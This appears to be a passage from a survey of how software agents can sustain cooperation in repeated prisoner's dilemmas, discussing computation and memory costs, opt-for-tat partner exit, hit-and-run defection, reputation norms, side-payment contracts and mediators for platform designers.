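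Delay is most informative when agents have similar hardware and honest replies take a predictable amount of time. Designers can help by keeping each exchange small. Mor and Rosenschein advise splitting information into small packets, which also limits what an agent loses if its partner sends nothing back.

### Charging for every step

Fortnow and Santhanam reduce an agent's payoff slightly for each step of computation, instead of making slow agents miss a turn. After t steps, the agent receives its payoff multiplied by (1 − d)^t, where d is small and depends on the agent's patience and the speed of its computer. They study games in which each player makes only one move and payoffs are never negative. If an agent's payoff were negative, discounting would give it a reason to delay its move to shrink the loss. The packet game creates a similar incentive when it lets an agent wait instead of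 accepting a $1 loss.

The main example shows when computing time matters. Alice sends Bob a number, and Bob wins if he can find its prime factors. In standard game theory Bob always wins, because the time he spends calculating doesn't count. If payoffs are discounted for that time, he wins if factoring is easy. If factoring is hard, as most computer scientists believe, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number and Bob gives up immediately.

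Counting rounds, by contrast, takes very little computation. Suppose each step of computation reduces A's total by one part in a million. In the 100-round game where counting raises that total from 300 to 302, counting would have to take more than 6,600 extra steps to cancel the gain, but a simple counter reads fewer than 200 bits over the whole game.

A charge on every step also applies to monitoring, so it destroys the grim-trigger equilibrium much as Rubinstein's charge for memory did. Each agent saves by not checking its partner's moves, and the partner then does best to defect. The blind counter even incurs a smaller charge than grim trigger, because it averages about four operations per block of 32 ticks while grim trigger makes 32 checks.

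Programs can also avoid the penalty for computing time by using more memory. Fortnow and Santhanam note that Bob could look up the factors in a table stored in his program, although the table would have to be impossibly large. The list that lets an agent defect in the last round takes only one step of computation per round. Fortnow and Santhanam also prove that every equilibrium of a finite game has a counterpart in their model, with payoffs that approach the original ones as the penalty shrinks to zero, so permanent defection is still an equilibrium.

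### Charging for the count alone

Computing costs can support cooperation only if they are high for counting and low for monitoring. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, achieve this in a general model where players choose Turing machines and incur costs for whatever resources the modeller specifies, such as time, memory or randomness.

In this version of the finite prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 5, 3, −3 and −5, and the game lasts N rounds. Before each round, both machines receive the other's last move as an input. Tit-for-tat only has to copy that input, so it needs no memory. A machine that uses memory incurs a one-time penalty α. Players discount payoffs by a factor of δ per round.

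The best reply to tit-for-tat, ignoring the charge, is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. That gains 2 points in round N, which are worth 2δ^N at the start. But the machine has to remember the round number, so the plan does not pay if

α ≥ 2δ^N.

Defecting before the last round gains 2 points but loses at least 6 in the next round. A machine without memory could defect at random and might happen to do so in the last round, but in a game of more than two rounds it is at least as likely to defect too early. Halpern and Pass show that it loses on average if δ is above 1/2. Two tit-for-tat machines are then in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round.

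The blind counter also fails in this model, because it needs memory even though it doesn't monitor its partner. Rubinstein's problem doesn't arise either, because tit-for-tat can retaliate here without the extra state that his machines needed. A system designer who penalizes memory use should therefore show each agent its partner's last move without penalty.

One difficulty is that the charge may have to be large. Over 100 rounds, α has to be only about 0.00005 if δ is 0.9, but about 0.73 if δ is 0.99. Software agents can play many rounds in a second, and their owners would value a payoff almost as much if it arrived a second later. Their δ is therefore nearly 1, and α has to be close to the full 2 points, far more than the natural cost of storing seven bits. The platform would have to impose the charge itself and find out which agents were keeping count.

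If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, the other can defect in the last round while the first still plays tit-for-tat. Both players then cooperate in every round but the last, much as two automata did when only one of them could count to the end.

Halpern and Pass propose testing whether remembering the round number is costly by showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether they behave differently. They note that competitive swimmers use lap counters. Such evidence matters because, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge, raising the cost of every alternative can make any computable strategy dominant.

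### Work done before the game

Neither Mor and Rosenschein's model nor Halpern and Pass's basic model penalizes players for the computation used to choose a strategy. So an agent designer can spend weeks looking for a way to cheat and then deploy a program that cheats quickly. Mor and Rosenschein acknowledge that they have "not yet handled" the complexity of design.

Halpern and Pass suggest that the effort of designing a strategy can also support cooperation. If a system designer publishes a cooperative program on a web page, anyone can use it without having to write their own, while any other strategy takes work to write. An owner who could gain only slightly by switching may not bother. In a finite game, the gain from defecting in the last round is small, so publishing a cooperative program might be enough to prevent it.

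The protection weakens as agents play more sessions, because a designer pays for a new program once and profits from it in every session. With the packet payoffs, an agent gains $1 per session by defecting in the last of a fixed number of rounds. Over ten sessions it would gain $10, which hardly covers an hour of programming, but over 10,000 it would gain $10,000. One designer could also sell the program to many owners, or give it away.

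## The case for letting agents leave bad partners

Under grim trigger, a single missed packet ends cooperation for the rest of the game. The victim can only keep retaliating, and an agent that missed by accident cannot restore cooperation. Both problems arise because the agents cannot change partners. If either can leave, a defector still loses a good partner, but the victim can look for a new one instead of continuing to retaliate.

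Mor and Rosenschein added the option to leave to their game partly for that reason. They noted that other researchers had handled vengeful strategies by excluding them from their analysis, which is unnecessary when agents can leave. They also cited a 1992 simulation by Vanberg and Congleton, who argued that leaving is the moral response to a defector. In that simulation, a program that never defects but leaves a partner that defects did better than tit-for-tat. Mor and Rosenschein call this strategy opt-for-tat, and later papers call it "out-for-tat".

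### The rules for opting out

The rules are the same as in the finite-time game, which lasts N ticks, except that a population of agents now plays in pairs and an agent can opt out at any tick. If either agent opts out, the pair splits and both normally earn nothing in that tick. Waiting does not split a pair. The platform randomly pairs all unattached agents at regular intervals. Each agent sees its own payoff after every tick, so it can work out what its partner did.

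Being able to leave doesn't change what perfect reasoners do if mutual defection gives them a higher payoff than leaving (Theorems 5 and 6). Any new partner would reason as the old one did, so switching wouldn't help, and backward induction still leads everyone to defect in every tick. The theorems don't cover the packet game, because mutual defection there costs each agent $1 and leaving costs nothing. Two defectors would therefore rather part, which stops their losses but doesn't get them any articles.

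Exit therefore helps only if some agents are cooperative to begin with. An agent can expect more from a cooperative partner than from an unknown one (Theorem 7). A cooperative agent never waits without provocation, so if B does, A can tell that B is not cooperative. A then gains by leaving, provided that another agent may be cooperative and that the platform finds A a new partner instantly (Theorem 8). Mor and Rosenschein admit in a footnote that instant rematching is "unjustifiable in any realistic setting".

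### What opt-for-tat guarantees

To decide perfectly when to leave, an agent would have to know how every other agent might behave and do a lot of computing. Mor and Rosenschein suggest aiming for a high security level instead. A strategy's security level is its lowest expected payoff across all the populations the agent might face. The competitive ratio is this level divided by a perfect optimiser's expected payoff, so a ratio near 1 means the simpler strategy does almost as well.

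Theorem 9 gives the security level of opt-for-tat. Suppose that each new partner is cooperative with a probability of at least q, and that an agent waits r ticks on average for a new partner, which is the rematching delay. Compared with earning R in every tick, a bad partner costs the agent R − S in the tick when it defects and another rR during the wait that follows. The total is (r + 1)R − S. Mor and Rosenschein put the expected number of bad partners at 1/q, so the agent can expect at least

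NR − (1/q)[(r + 1)R − S].

For the packets, R is $1 and S is −$2. If the game lasts 1,000 ticks, one partner in four is cooperative, and the delay is two ticks, each bad partner costs $5. Four of them cost $20, so opt-for-tat guarantees $980 of a possible $1,000.

The estimate is slightly cautious. If one partner in four is cooperative, an agent meets four partners on average, but the last is the cooperative one, so only three are bad. It doesn't matter if a bad partner cooperates for a long time before it defects, because the agent earns R in the meantime.

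By Theorem 10, no strategy can earn more than NR plus a constant. If that constant is also $20, opt-for-tat earns at least 980/1,020, or 96%, of what the best strategy could. In a game of 100 ticks, that minimum falls to 80/120, or 67%, so the advice suits long games better than short ones.

Opt-for-tat also copes better with accidents. Suppose the network loses a packet in one exchange out of a hundred. A pair of grim triggers would earn about $100 each before the first lost packet, then earn nothing or lose money afterwards. An agent playing opt-for-tat would have to search again after each lost packet, at a cost of up to $20, but would still finish a 1,000-tick game with roughly $800.

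The weak point is the assumption that q never falls. Cooperators that find each other stay together, which takes them out of the pool. Suppose that 500 agents play opt-for-tat and 500 always defect, and that defectors leave each other too. About 250 cooperators find each other in the first round. The other 250 return to the pool with all 500 defectors, so the share of cooperators there falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/4, 1/5 and so on in later rounds. With a delay of two ticks, a cooperator in a 1,000-tick game would meet about five defectors on average instead of one. That would cost it about $27 instead of $5, which is still small. If pairs of defectors stayed together, the pool would remain half cooperative.

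### Advice for a platform

Mor and Rosenschein turned these results into guidelines for a system designer whose users exchange information:

- Make sure that a large enough share of the agents are cooperative at the start, for example by building some into the system, and tell users that these agents exist.
- Advise users to split the information they send into small packets.
- Advise users to play opt-for-tat, which means sending packets for as long as the partner does, and leaving to find a new partner as soon as a packet fails to arrive in time.
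- Tell users what this strategy guarantees them.

The first guideline raises q. Because q has to stay at that level throughout the game, a platform should add a new cooperator to the pool whenever one of its own cooperators settles with a partner. Each of these house agents costs the platform $2 whenever it meets a defector.

Small packets can reduce the loss from bad partners. Suppose a complete exchange is worth $1,000 to each side, and the agents could split it into 1,000 packets worth $1 each or ten packets worth $100 each. With instant rematching, a bad partner costs R − S, which is $3 for the small packets and $300 for the large ones. Three bad partners would cost $9 with small packets and $900 with large ones.

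Mor and Rosenschein thought it reasonable to assume that many users would follow this advice. But the guarantee shows only that opt-for-tat is safe. A designer who expects everyone else to play it might do better with a program that cheats each new partner and then leaves.

### Hit-and-run defection

Such a program earns T from each cooperator it meets and then waits r ticks for the next one. An agent that stays with a cooperator earns R in each of those r + 1 ticks. Hit-and-run defection therefore loses only if

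(r + 1)R > T.

With the packet payoffs, the delay has to be longer than one tick. The table assumes that every victim is a cooperator. Its last column gives opt-for-tat's guarantee over 1,000 ticks when q is 0.25.

| Delay (r) | Hit-and-run earns per victim | Cooperating earns in the same time | Opt-for-tat guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 | $1 | $988 |
| 1 | $2 | $2 | $984 |
| 2 | $2 | $3 | $980 |
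| 5 | $2 | $6 | $968 |
| 20 | $2 | $21 | $908 |

The condition appears in the proof of Theorem 10, but apparently the wrong way round. According to the proof, a defector loses if (r + 1)R is *less* than T, and permanent defection is the only equilibrium if it is more. For a delay of two ticks, that would mean an agent loses by earning $3 from cooperating when it could have earned $2 by defecting. Mor and Rosenschein printed the same inequality in the 1995 conference proceedings, so the mistake is not a copying error in the online version.

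With the inequality corrected, Theorem 10 is in tension with Theorem 8. Theorem 8 assumes instant rematching, so r is zero and Theorem 10's condition becomes R > T, which is never true in a prisoner's dilemma. Instant rematching makes it easiest for victims to leave, but it also makes hit-and-run defection profitable.

In a long game, a modest delay resolves most of this tension. When q is 0.25 and r is 2, a victim can expect to spend 11 ticks waiting or with bad partners, and to lose $6 to those partners, before it finds a cooperator. Leaving is worthwhile if more than about 17 ticks remain. A designer can therefore set the delay well above the threshold and still give victims a good reason to leave. But the delay also punishes victims, because the platform cannot tell from a split which partner was at fault.

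House cooperators create a further problem for Theorem 10. Its proof deals with short delays by arguing that everyone would defect, which contradicts the assumption that some agents cooperate. But house agents cooperate whatever the others do, so the contradiction doesn't arise. If they made up 90% of the pool and rematching were instant, a hit-and-run defector would earn $1.70 per tick on average, well above the theorem's limit in a long game.

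Hit-and-run defection pays best when cooperators are common. With instant rematching, it earns more than staying with a cooperator only if more than two-thirds of new partners are cooperators, because defectors cost each other $1 when they meet. This may be why exit often reduces defection without eliminating it. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) describes earlier work on a model in which pairs stay together only if both agents cooperate. The population settled into a stable mix of cooperators and defectors.

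Random matching can also fail when almost everyone is cooperative. If all the other agents have settled into pairs, the only two in the pool may be a defector and its latest victim, and the platform will put them back together. Agents playing opt-for-tat don't remember past partners, so the defector can exploit the same agent repeatedly. The platform could prevent this by refusing to rematch a pair that has just split. But no matching rule deters defection in the last tick, because nobody needs a partner after that. Mor and Rosenschein still rely on the cost of counting to prevent last-tick defection.

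### The price of a fresh start

Another way to deter hit-and-run defection is to make the start of every partnership unrewarding. In the trust-building periods that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara studied in 2009, new partners defect on each other for a few rounds before they start to cooperate, so an agent that cheats and leaves has to go through those rounds again with its next partner.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, work out how long this "hazing period" must be. In their model, each agent follows a fixed sequence of moves, and a pair goes back to the beginning whenever the two agents' moves differ. If agents care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one, the number of opening defections must be greater than

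(T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1, so one opening defection is not quite enough. An agent that cheated every second round would alternately earn 1 and 5, averaging 3, the same as cooperating. With two opening defections, the average falls to 2.33, so cheating earns less than cooperating. In the packet game, one opening defection is enough, because a cheat would alternately lose $1 and gain $2, averaging 50 cents a round, compared with $1 for cooperating.

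Trust-building can survive frequent accidental restarts. Russell and colleagues also let pairs restart by chance even when their moves agreed. If sequences are long enough and agents are patient enough, some cooperative sequence remains stable when the chance of a restart in each round is below (R − P)/(T − P). This threshold is 1/2 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and 2/3 for the packets.

Agents may spend more time on hazing than they need to, though. Russell and colleagues studied which sequences spread under replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common and the rest become less common. Populations were more likely to settle on sequences with long hazing periods than on the most efficient sequence, and the most efficient one became less likely as the agents' sequences grew longer.

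A platform cannot recommend both trust-building and opt-for-tat, because trust-building opens with defection and an agent playing opt-for-tat leaves at the first defection. A rematching delay has an effect on cheats similar to that of trust-building, without requiring anyone to defect. Partners could also start with very small packets and gradually increase the size, so that a cheat would have to return to small packets with each new partner.

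Exit is a weaker punishment if defectors can return under new names. Opt-for-tat ignores names. An agent designer could improve it by refusing partners that have cheated before, but this works only if new names are hard to get. Friedman and Resnick analysed the effects of easily replaced identities in 2001. When new names are easy to get, any newcomer might be a returning cheat, so agents have a reason to treat honest newcomers badly too.

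A registration fee places more of that cost on the cheats. With instant rematching, a hit-and-run defector in the packet game earns $1 more per victim than it would by cooperating for that tick. If one defection makes a name useless, a fee of more than $1 per name cancels the gain, while an honest agent pays the fee only once. But a name becomes useless only if future partners learn what its owner did, which requires shared records of past conduct.

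### When everyone ends up alone

The freedom to refuse partners can also leave agents with nobody to play. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 30 players with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player estimated the payoff it could expect from every other player, starting at 3. It offered a game to the player it rated highest and refused any player whose rating had fallen below 1.6. After each generation, the more successful strategies replaced the others, with some random changes.

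Most populations came to cooperate almost fully. In nearly all the others, each player defected once against every partner and cooperated from then on. But under some settings, populations of "wallflowers" emerged, players who defected against one another a few times and then stopped playing altogether.

Intolerance was one cause of isolation. In the standard setting, an agent updated the payoff it expected from a partner to 70% of its old estimate plus 30% of the latest payoff. A cooperator that met a defector lowered its estimate from 3 to 2.1 and was still willing to play again. When Ashlock and colleagues reduced the weight on the old estimate to 40%, the estimate fell to 1.2 and the cooperator refused all further games after one defection. Some populations then became trapped in isolation. The same happened when they raised the payoff for having an offer refused from 1 to 2.75, nearly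 as much as the payoff for mutual cooperation.

Opt-for-tat is just as intolerant, but an agent that plays it returns to the pool and tries again, so it is less likely to end up alone. The results still suggest that a system designer should not reward idleness too well. They also support the advice to seed a population with cooperators. Ashlock and colleagues reasoned that a lone cooperator among defectors may die out because it has nobody to cooperate with, but two can find each other. They doubled the population to 60, which raised the expected number of initial cooperators from about 1.5 to 3, and gave players more time to meet. With both changes, no wallflower populations appeared.

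An agent can also leave temporarily. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) studies groups of three in which a player can sit out a round for a small, safe payoff and then rejoin the same group. Cooperation reached about 94% in simulations. The most successful strategies punished a defection by sitting out and defecting, one after the other, and returned to full cooperation within three rounds. These strategies made up less than 1% of those available, but the population used them more than 96% of the time. Without them, cooperation fell to 71.5%. An agent with few alternative partners could use this kind of temporary exit, whereas opt-for-tat would leave it searching for a new partner.

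### Agents that learn whom to play

In all these models, the rule for leaving was either set in advance or evolved over many generations. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested whether selfish agents would learn to use partner choice well during their own training. The agents learned by trial and error from their own payoffs, which were 4, 3, 1 or 0. Before each game, an agent saw every other agent's last move and picked an opponent, who could not refuse.

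The agents first learned to defect. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had also learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, but they did this to exploit them. From about episode 5,000, agents increasingly retaliated against defectors, and exploitation became less rewarding. By episode 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents were playing something like tit-for-tat. When Anastassacos and colleagues matched agents at random instead, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

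Because agents saw only each other's last move, an agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself, and others were less likely to pick it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated often earned the most, although they depended on others to punish defectors.

Later work let agents learn when to leave as well. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) summarises two of these studies. Leung and Turrini (2024) gave agents signals about how a potential partner behaved. In *Defection at first sight* (2026), agents had no prior information about their partners and learned opt-for-tat to avoid exploitation.

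Russell and colleagues then asked when a population that follows opt-for-tat's leaving rule will learn to cooperate. In their model, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Each agent has its own probability of cooperating and adjusts it by policy gradient, a learning method that makes an action more likely when larger total rewards follow it. In each two-round episode, the agent plays a randomly drawn partner, keeps that partner if both cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one for the second round.

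Cooperating in the first round gives the agent a chance to keep its partner, but only if the partner cooperates too. The partners it keeps are therefore more cooperative than average. If m is the average probability of cooperating in the population, an agent that defects in the first round draws a new partner, which will cooperate with probability m. For an agent that cooperates, the probability is m plus the variance of these probabilities across the population. The benefit of cooperating is therefore b times the variance. The cost is c in each of the two rounds, so on average cooperation grows only if

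b × variance > 2c.

If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and cooperation declines. The variance is highest, at 1/4, when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, so b must be more than 8c. Russell and colleagues state the requirement as b > 4c, which appears to be a slip, since it would follow only if the cost were c instead of 2c. The packet game meets neither requirement. A useful packet costs $1 more to send than an empty one and is worth $3 to the partner, so b is only 3c.

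In this model, keeping defectors together works just as well as keeping cooperators together, because an agent that defects risks being stuck with another defector, which lowers its prospects by the same amount. This matches the earlier example of 1,000 agents, where the pool stayed half cooperative if pairs of defectors did not split.

The condition describes average behaviour, and actual learners can deviate from it. In one set of simulations, Russell and colleagues set b to 3 and c to 0.1 and started with a variance of 0.05. That gives a benefit of 0.15 and a cost of 0.2, so cooperation should have declined, yet a group of cooperators formed alongside a group of defectors. Each agent learns from a random sample of games, so the agents drift apart and variance increases. In simulations where every agent began by cooperating half the time, faster learning was enough to produce a cooperative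 group.

The result complicates the advice to seed a population with cooperators. Suppose that b is $30 and c is $1, so the variance has to exceed 0.067. Ordinary agents cooperate 10% of the time, and the platform adds house agents that always cooperate:

| House agents' share of the population | Variance | Benefit (b × variance) | Cost (2c) | Cooperation among ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
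| 0% | 0 | $0 | $2 | declines |
| 5% | 0.038 | $1.15 | $2 | declines |
| 20% | 0.130 | $3.89 | $2 | grows |
| 50% | 0.203 | $6.08 | $2 | grows |
| 95% | 0.038 | $1.15 | $2 | declines |

Seeding works if house agents make up between about 9% and 91% of the population. Below about 9%, an agent willing to keep a good partner is too unlikely to find one, which agrees with Mor and Rosenschein's advice to start with a large enough share of cooperators. Above about 91%, good partners are so common that losing one hardly matters. In their formula, by contrast, more cooperators always raise the guarantee. The formula measures how safe it is to cooperate, but an agent that can cooperate very safely may still earn more by defecting.

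Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet, because an agent has more rounds in which to benefit from a good partner. But if everyone is equally cooperative, a new partner is as good as the old one however long the episode lasts. A rematching delay would help, because an agent that lost its partner would miss some rounds even in an all-cooperator population.

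## The case for changing the rules: payments, reputation, mediators and contracts

Limited memory and slow computation support cooperation only until agents improve, and the freedom to leave helps only if enough agents are cooperative to begin with. A system designer can avoid depending on either by adding rules that make cooperation the best choice even for perfect reasoners.

Axelrod gave advice along these lines in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He suggested that reformers should:

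- lengthen the "shadow of the future" by making encounters last longer or happen more often
- change the payoffs
- teach people to care about one another
- teach them to reciprocate
- improve their ability to recognise past partners and remember what they did.

Agents would cooperate if their owners built them to care enough about their partners' points. When T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates loses one point and gives its partner two, so it would always cooperate if it valued each of its partner's points more than half as much as one of its own. But an owner who cares only about their own points has no reason to build such an agent. The agent designer also decides whether an agent reciprocates. The system designer controls the length of encounters, the payoffs and the records.

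Axelrod pointed out that a reformer doesn't have to remove the dilemma, as long as the long-term gain from cooperating exceeds the short-term gain from defecting. So a modest fine can be enough, such as the 50-cent charge on empty packets that halved the threshold for grim trigger.

### Paying agents to cooperate

Fines require someone with the power to collect them. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a sponsor who lacks that power and can only promise payments. They proved that the least the sponsor must pay to make an outcome the only reasonable one is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can gain one point by defecting on a cooperator, so the sponsor must pay (3 − 2) + (3 − 2), or 2 points per round, for mutual cooperation.

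For example, the sponsor could promise one point to each agent if both cooperate and 1.1 points to an agent that cooperates alone. If the other agent cooperates, A then earns 3 points whether it cooperates or defects. If the other agent defects, A earns 1.1 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is never worse than defecting and sometimes better.

The sponsor gets little for its money, because it spends 2 points to raise the agents' combined payoff from 2 to 4. It would pay only if cooperation also benefited the sponsor or someone else. A platform that could charge for entry might recover the money with a fee of one point per agent per round. Agents that cooperated would still finish with 2 points each, compared with 1 from mutual defection elsewhere.

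A sponsor can bring about an outcome by promising payments it never has to make if and only if that outcome is already an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server earns 6 and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4, but two agents that share a server each earn half as much. The sponsor promises 10 to the first agent if both choose the fast server, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now the first agent's dominant choice and the slow one is the second's, so they never share a server and the sponsor never pays.

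A sponsor can use the same method to remove a bad equilibrium from a repeated game. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each owner chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection:

| A's program | B uses grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| grim trigger | 10 | 4 |
| always defect | 7 | 5 |

Both agents using grim trigger is an equilibrium, but so is both defecting. If the sponsor promises 1.1 points to an owner whose grim trigger meets a permanent defector, the 4 becomes 5.1 and grim trigger is the better choice in both columns. Both owners then choose it, so the sponsor pays nothing. If the owners had more programs to choose from, the sponsor would need to make more promises. It would also have to see the programs and not just their moves, which Monderer and Tennenholtz consider realistic for an administrator who runs algorithms that users submit.

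### Contracts between the agents

Agents can also create the incentive themselves. Suppose they sign a contract under which an agent that defects alone pays the other 1.5 points. A's payoffs become:

| A's move | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 1.5 |
| defect | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and no money changes hands when both agents cooperate. Any payment above one point would work. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example with 3 points subtracted from every payoff.

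Agents could reproduce the contract's payments without signing anything if each promised to pay the other 1.5 points for cooperating. The two payments would cancel out if both cooperated, and a lone defector would owe 1.5. But Jackson and Wilkie (2000) showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* that agents may prefer to make other promises.

In their example, two agents decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. A contribution costs 5 points. The first is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3, so T, R, P and S are 4, 2, 0 and −1. If each agent promises the other 2 points for contributing, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium. But suppose B makes that promise and A instead promises B 1.1 points for every contribution, including A's own:

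| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | A 1.8, B 2.2 | A −0.1, B 3.1 |
| A does not | A 2.9, B 0.1 | A 0, B 0 |

A now does better by not contributing, whatever B does. B's best reply is to contribute and earn 0.1. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, while the combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. B could do the same to A. Jackson and Wilkie prove that in any equilibrium where the agents don't randomise, each must get at least what it could secure if it were the only one making promises. That is 3 points each, but together the two agents can never earn more than 4, so the only equilibria are ones where agents choose their promises at random, and these are inefficient.

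The problem doesn't affect every prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects while paying its partner just enough to cooperate earns about T − (P − S). This is more than R if

T + S > R + P.

Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition, so one-sided promises fail with them. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the two sums are equal, as they are for the packets, so this argument does not rule out cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe the failure as though it applied to the prisoner's dilemma in general. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) are more careful, citing a 1997 result by Ziss that the efficient outcome cannot be achieved in "certain" prisoner's dilemmas.

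### Contracts that need consent

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, agents can offer each other money but not ask for it, so an agent that wants more than an equal share can get it only by manipulating the other's choice of move. If contracts need both agents' consent, an agent can ask the other for a payment directly and has no reason to manipulate its choice.

Haupt and colleagues study a setting in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. They show that every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible combined payoff. The proposer only has to make the others slightly better off than they would be without a contract and keeps the rest, so it earns the most when the total is as large as possible.

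However, the agent that proposes the contract takes nearly all the gain from cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A could propose a contract in which B pays A 0.9 if both cooperate, and an agent that defects alone pays the other 2.5. Cooperation is then dominant, and A earns 2.9 while B earns 1.1. B accepts because it would earn only 1 from mutual defection. Letting both agents propose contracts does not solve this problem, because the outcome can then be inefficient again, as Haupt and colleagues found.

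A system designer could choose the proposer at random or have the agents take turns, which would even out the gains over many contracts. More simply, the platform could write a standard contract with equal shares. Tewolde and colleagues had every agent propose a contract and then held a vote to choose one. They did not present all the proposals for acceptance at once, because agents would struggle to settle on the same one if several were similar.

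*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) retains one-sided promises but limits the size of each. In each stage, every agent can pledge payments up to a cap. The pledges become public, and the agents vote on whether to continue. If any agent votes against continuing, the pledging ends and the agents play the game with the pledges made so far.

Their main example shows how the stages work, although it isn't a prisoner's dilemma. In it, two agents, A and B, can each keep their present data format or switch to a new one. If both keep it, each gets 0. If both switch, A gains 10 and B loses 3. If only one switches, each loses 2. Keeping the old format is the only equilibrium, although A could easily compensate B.

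If A could make only one promise, of any size, it would pledge just enough to stop B from backing out once A had switched. That would be about one point, which would leave B with −2 instead of 0. If pledges are capped at one point per stage, A instead pledges one point in each of six stages, and both then switch, which gives A 4 and B 3. If A stops pledging early, B keeps the old format and A gets nothing. B's threat to keep the old format works because an agent that switches alone loses 2 points, and a one-point pledge is too small to make up for that loss.

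Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, agents who start at an equilibrium can use a series of small enough pledges to reach any division of the highest combined payoff that leaves everyone better off. The agents still have to agree on a division, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as equal shares. They acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that agents will find the good equilibrium, but they expect the damage from a bad one to be limited because any agent can stop the process after the first small pledges.

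They also consider a simpler rule that lets agents make pledges of any size and then gives each agent the power to cancel them all. They call this unrealistic in most settings, because it lets one party void another's binding contract. But a software platform could easily implement the rule by treating pledges as drafts until every agent confirms them.

### Mediators

Agents that cannot pay each other can use a mediator, a third party to which they may hand their move and whose rule for playing it is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are:

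| A's choice | B delegates | B defects | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For A, delegating is never worse than defecting and is better if B also delegates, so it weakly dominates defecting even in a single exchange. A cannot be exploited by delegating, because the mediator cooperates on A's behalf only when B has also delegated and can no longer defect.

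Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent facing a defector earns 1 whether or not it delegates. If the mediator charges 0.1 points, delegating is better only if A thinks B is more than 10% likely to delegate. If the platform instead pays agents 0.1 points to delegate, delegating is strictly better than defecting whatever B does. A system designer should therefore make the mediator free to use, or pay agents a small amount to use it.

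Mediation is harder in large groups. The mediator in Tewolde and colleagues' proof cooperates only if everyone delegates, so in a group of a hundred, one broken agent would end cooperation for all. A mediator that tolerated up to ten holdouts would be more robust, but each agent would then have an incentive to hold out.

### Reputation

A contract or a mediator can produce cooperation between agents that will never meet again. Reputation works only if agents expect to play again, possibly with different partners, and can find out enough about a partner's past.

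An alarm is one of the simplest ways for agents to share information about defections. In *Distributed Games* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1999), two owners each send one agent to every location on a network, and the agents play the games in a random order. An agent knows its location but not how many games have taken place. It cooperates unless it has received an alarm, and it broadcasts one if its partner defects.

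With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and ten locations, an owner that programs one agent to defect gains a point in that agent's game but loses a point in each later game. On average, 4.5 of the other nine games come later. The owner would like to defect only in the last game, but an agent that has received no message cannot tell whether its game is the first or the last. The owner's other agents could send messages to help it count the games, but any message makes the other owner's agents defect. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that cooperation is an equilibrium if there are enough locations.

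An alarm punishes everyone who plays later, which is acceptable with two owners but not with thousands. A larger system needs a record for each agent, and a list of past moves is not enough. Suppose agents defect on any partner that has ever defected. B, which has never defected, meets C, which has, and expects C to defect again. If B defects too, it earns 1 instead of 0 in this round, but its own record now contains a defection, so it will earn 1 instead of 2 in every later round. When δ is 0.8, B can expect four more rounds, so by punishing C it would gain one point now and lose four later. B therefore prefers to cooperate and let C exploit it, so the threat of punishment does not deter C.

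B can safely punish C only if others can tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. To do that, they need to know whether C deserved it, which depends on whom C had defected on and whether that agent deserved it, and so on back to the start. Tewolde and colleagues use a rule called the standing norm, which they attribute to Sugden (1986). Every agent starts with a good label and loses it by defecting on a partner whose label is good. Defecting on a partner whose label is bad doesn't change an agent's own label.

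In Tewolde and colleagues' wording of the strategy, an agent cooperates with any good partner, even if its own label is bad. Cooperating cannot be a best reply for an agent with a bad label, because its good partner will defect and nothing the agent does will restore its label. The proof works if both agents defect whenever either has a bad label.

Permanent bad labels make the system as vulnerable to accidents as grim trigger is. A designer could instead let an agent regain its good label by cooperating once while a good partner defects on it. An agent that defected would gain one point and lose two in the next round, so this rule still deters defection if δ is at least 1/2. An accidental defection would disrupt two rounds of the agent's play instead of all the remaining rounds.

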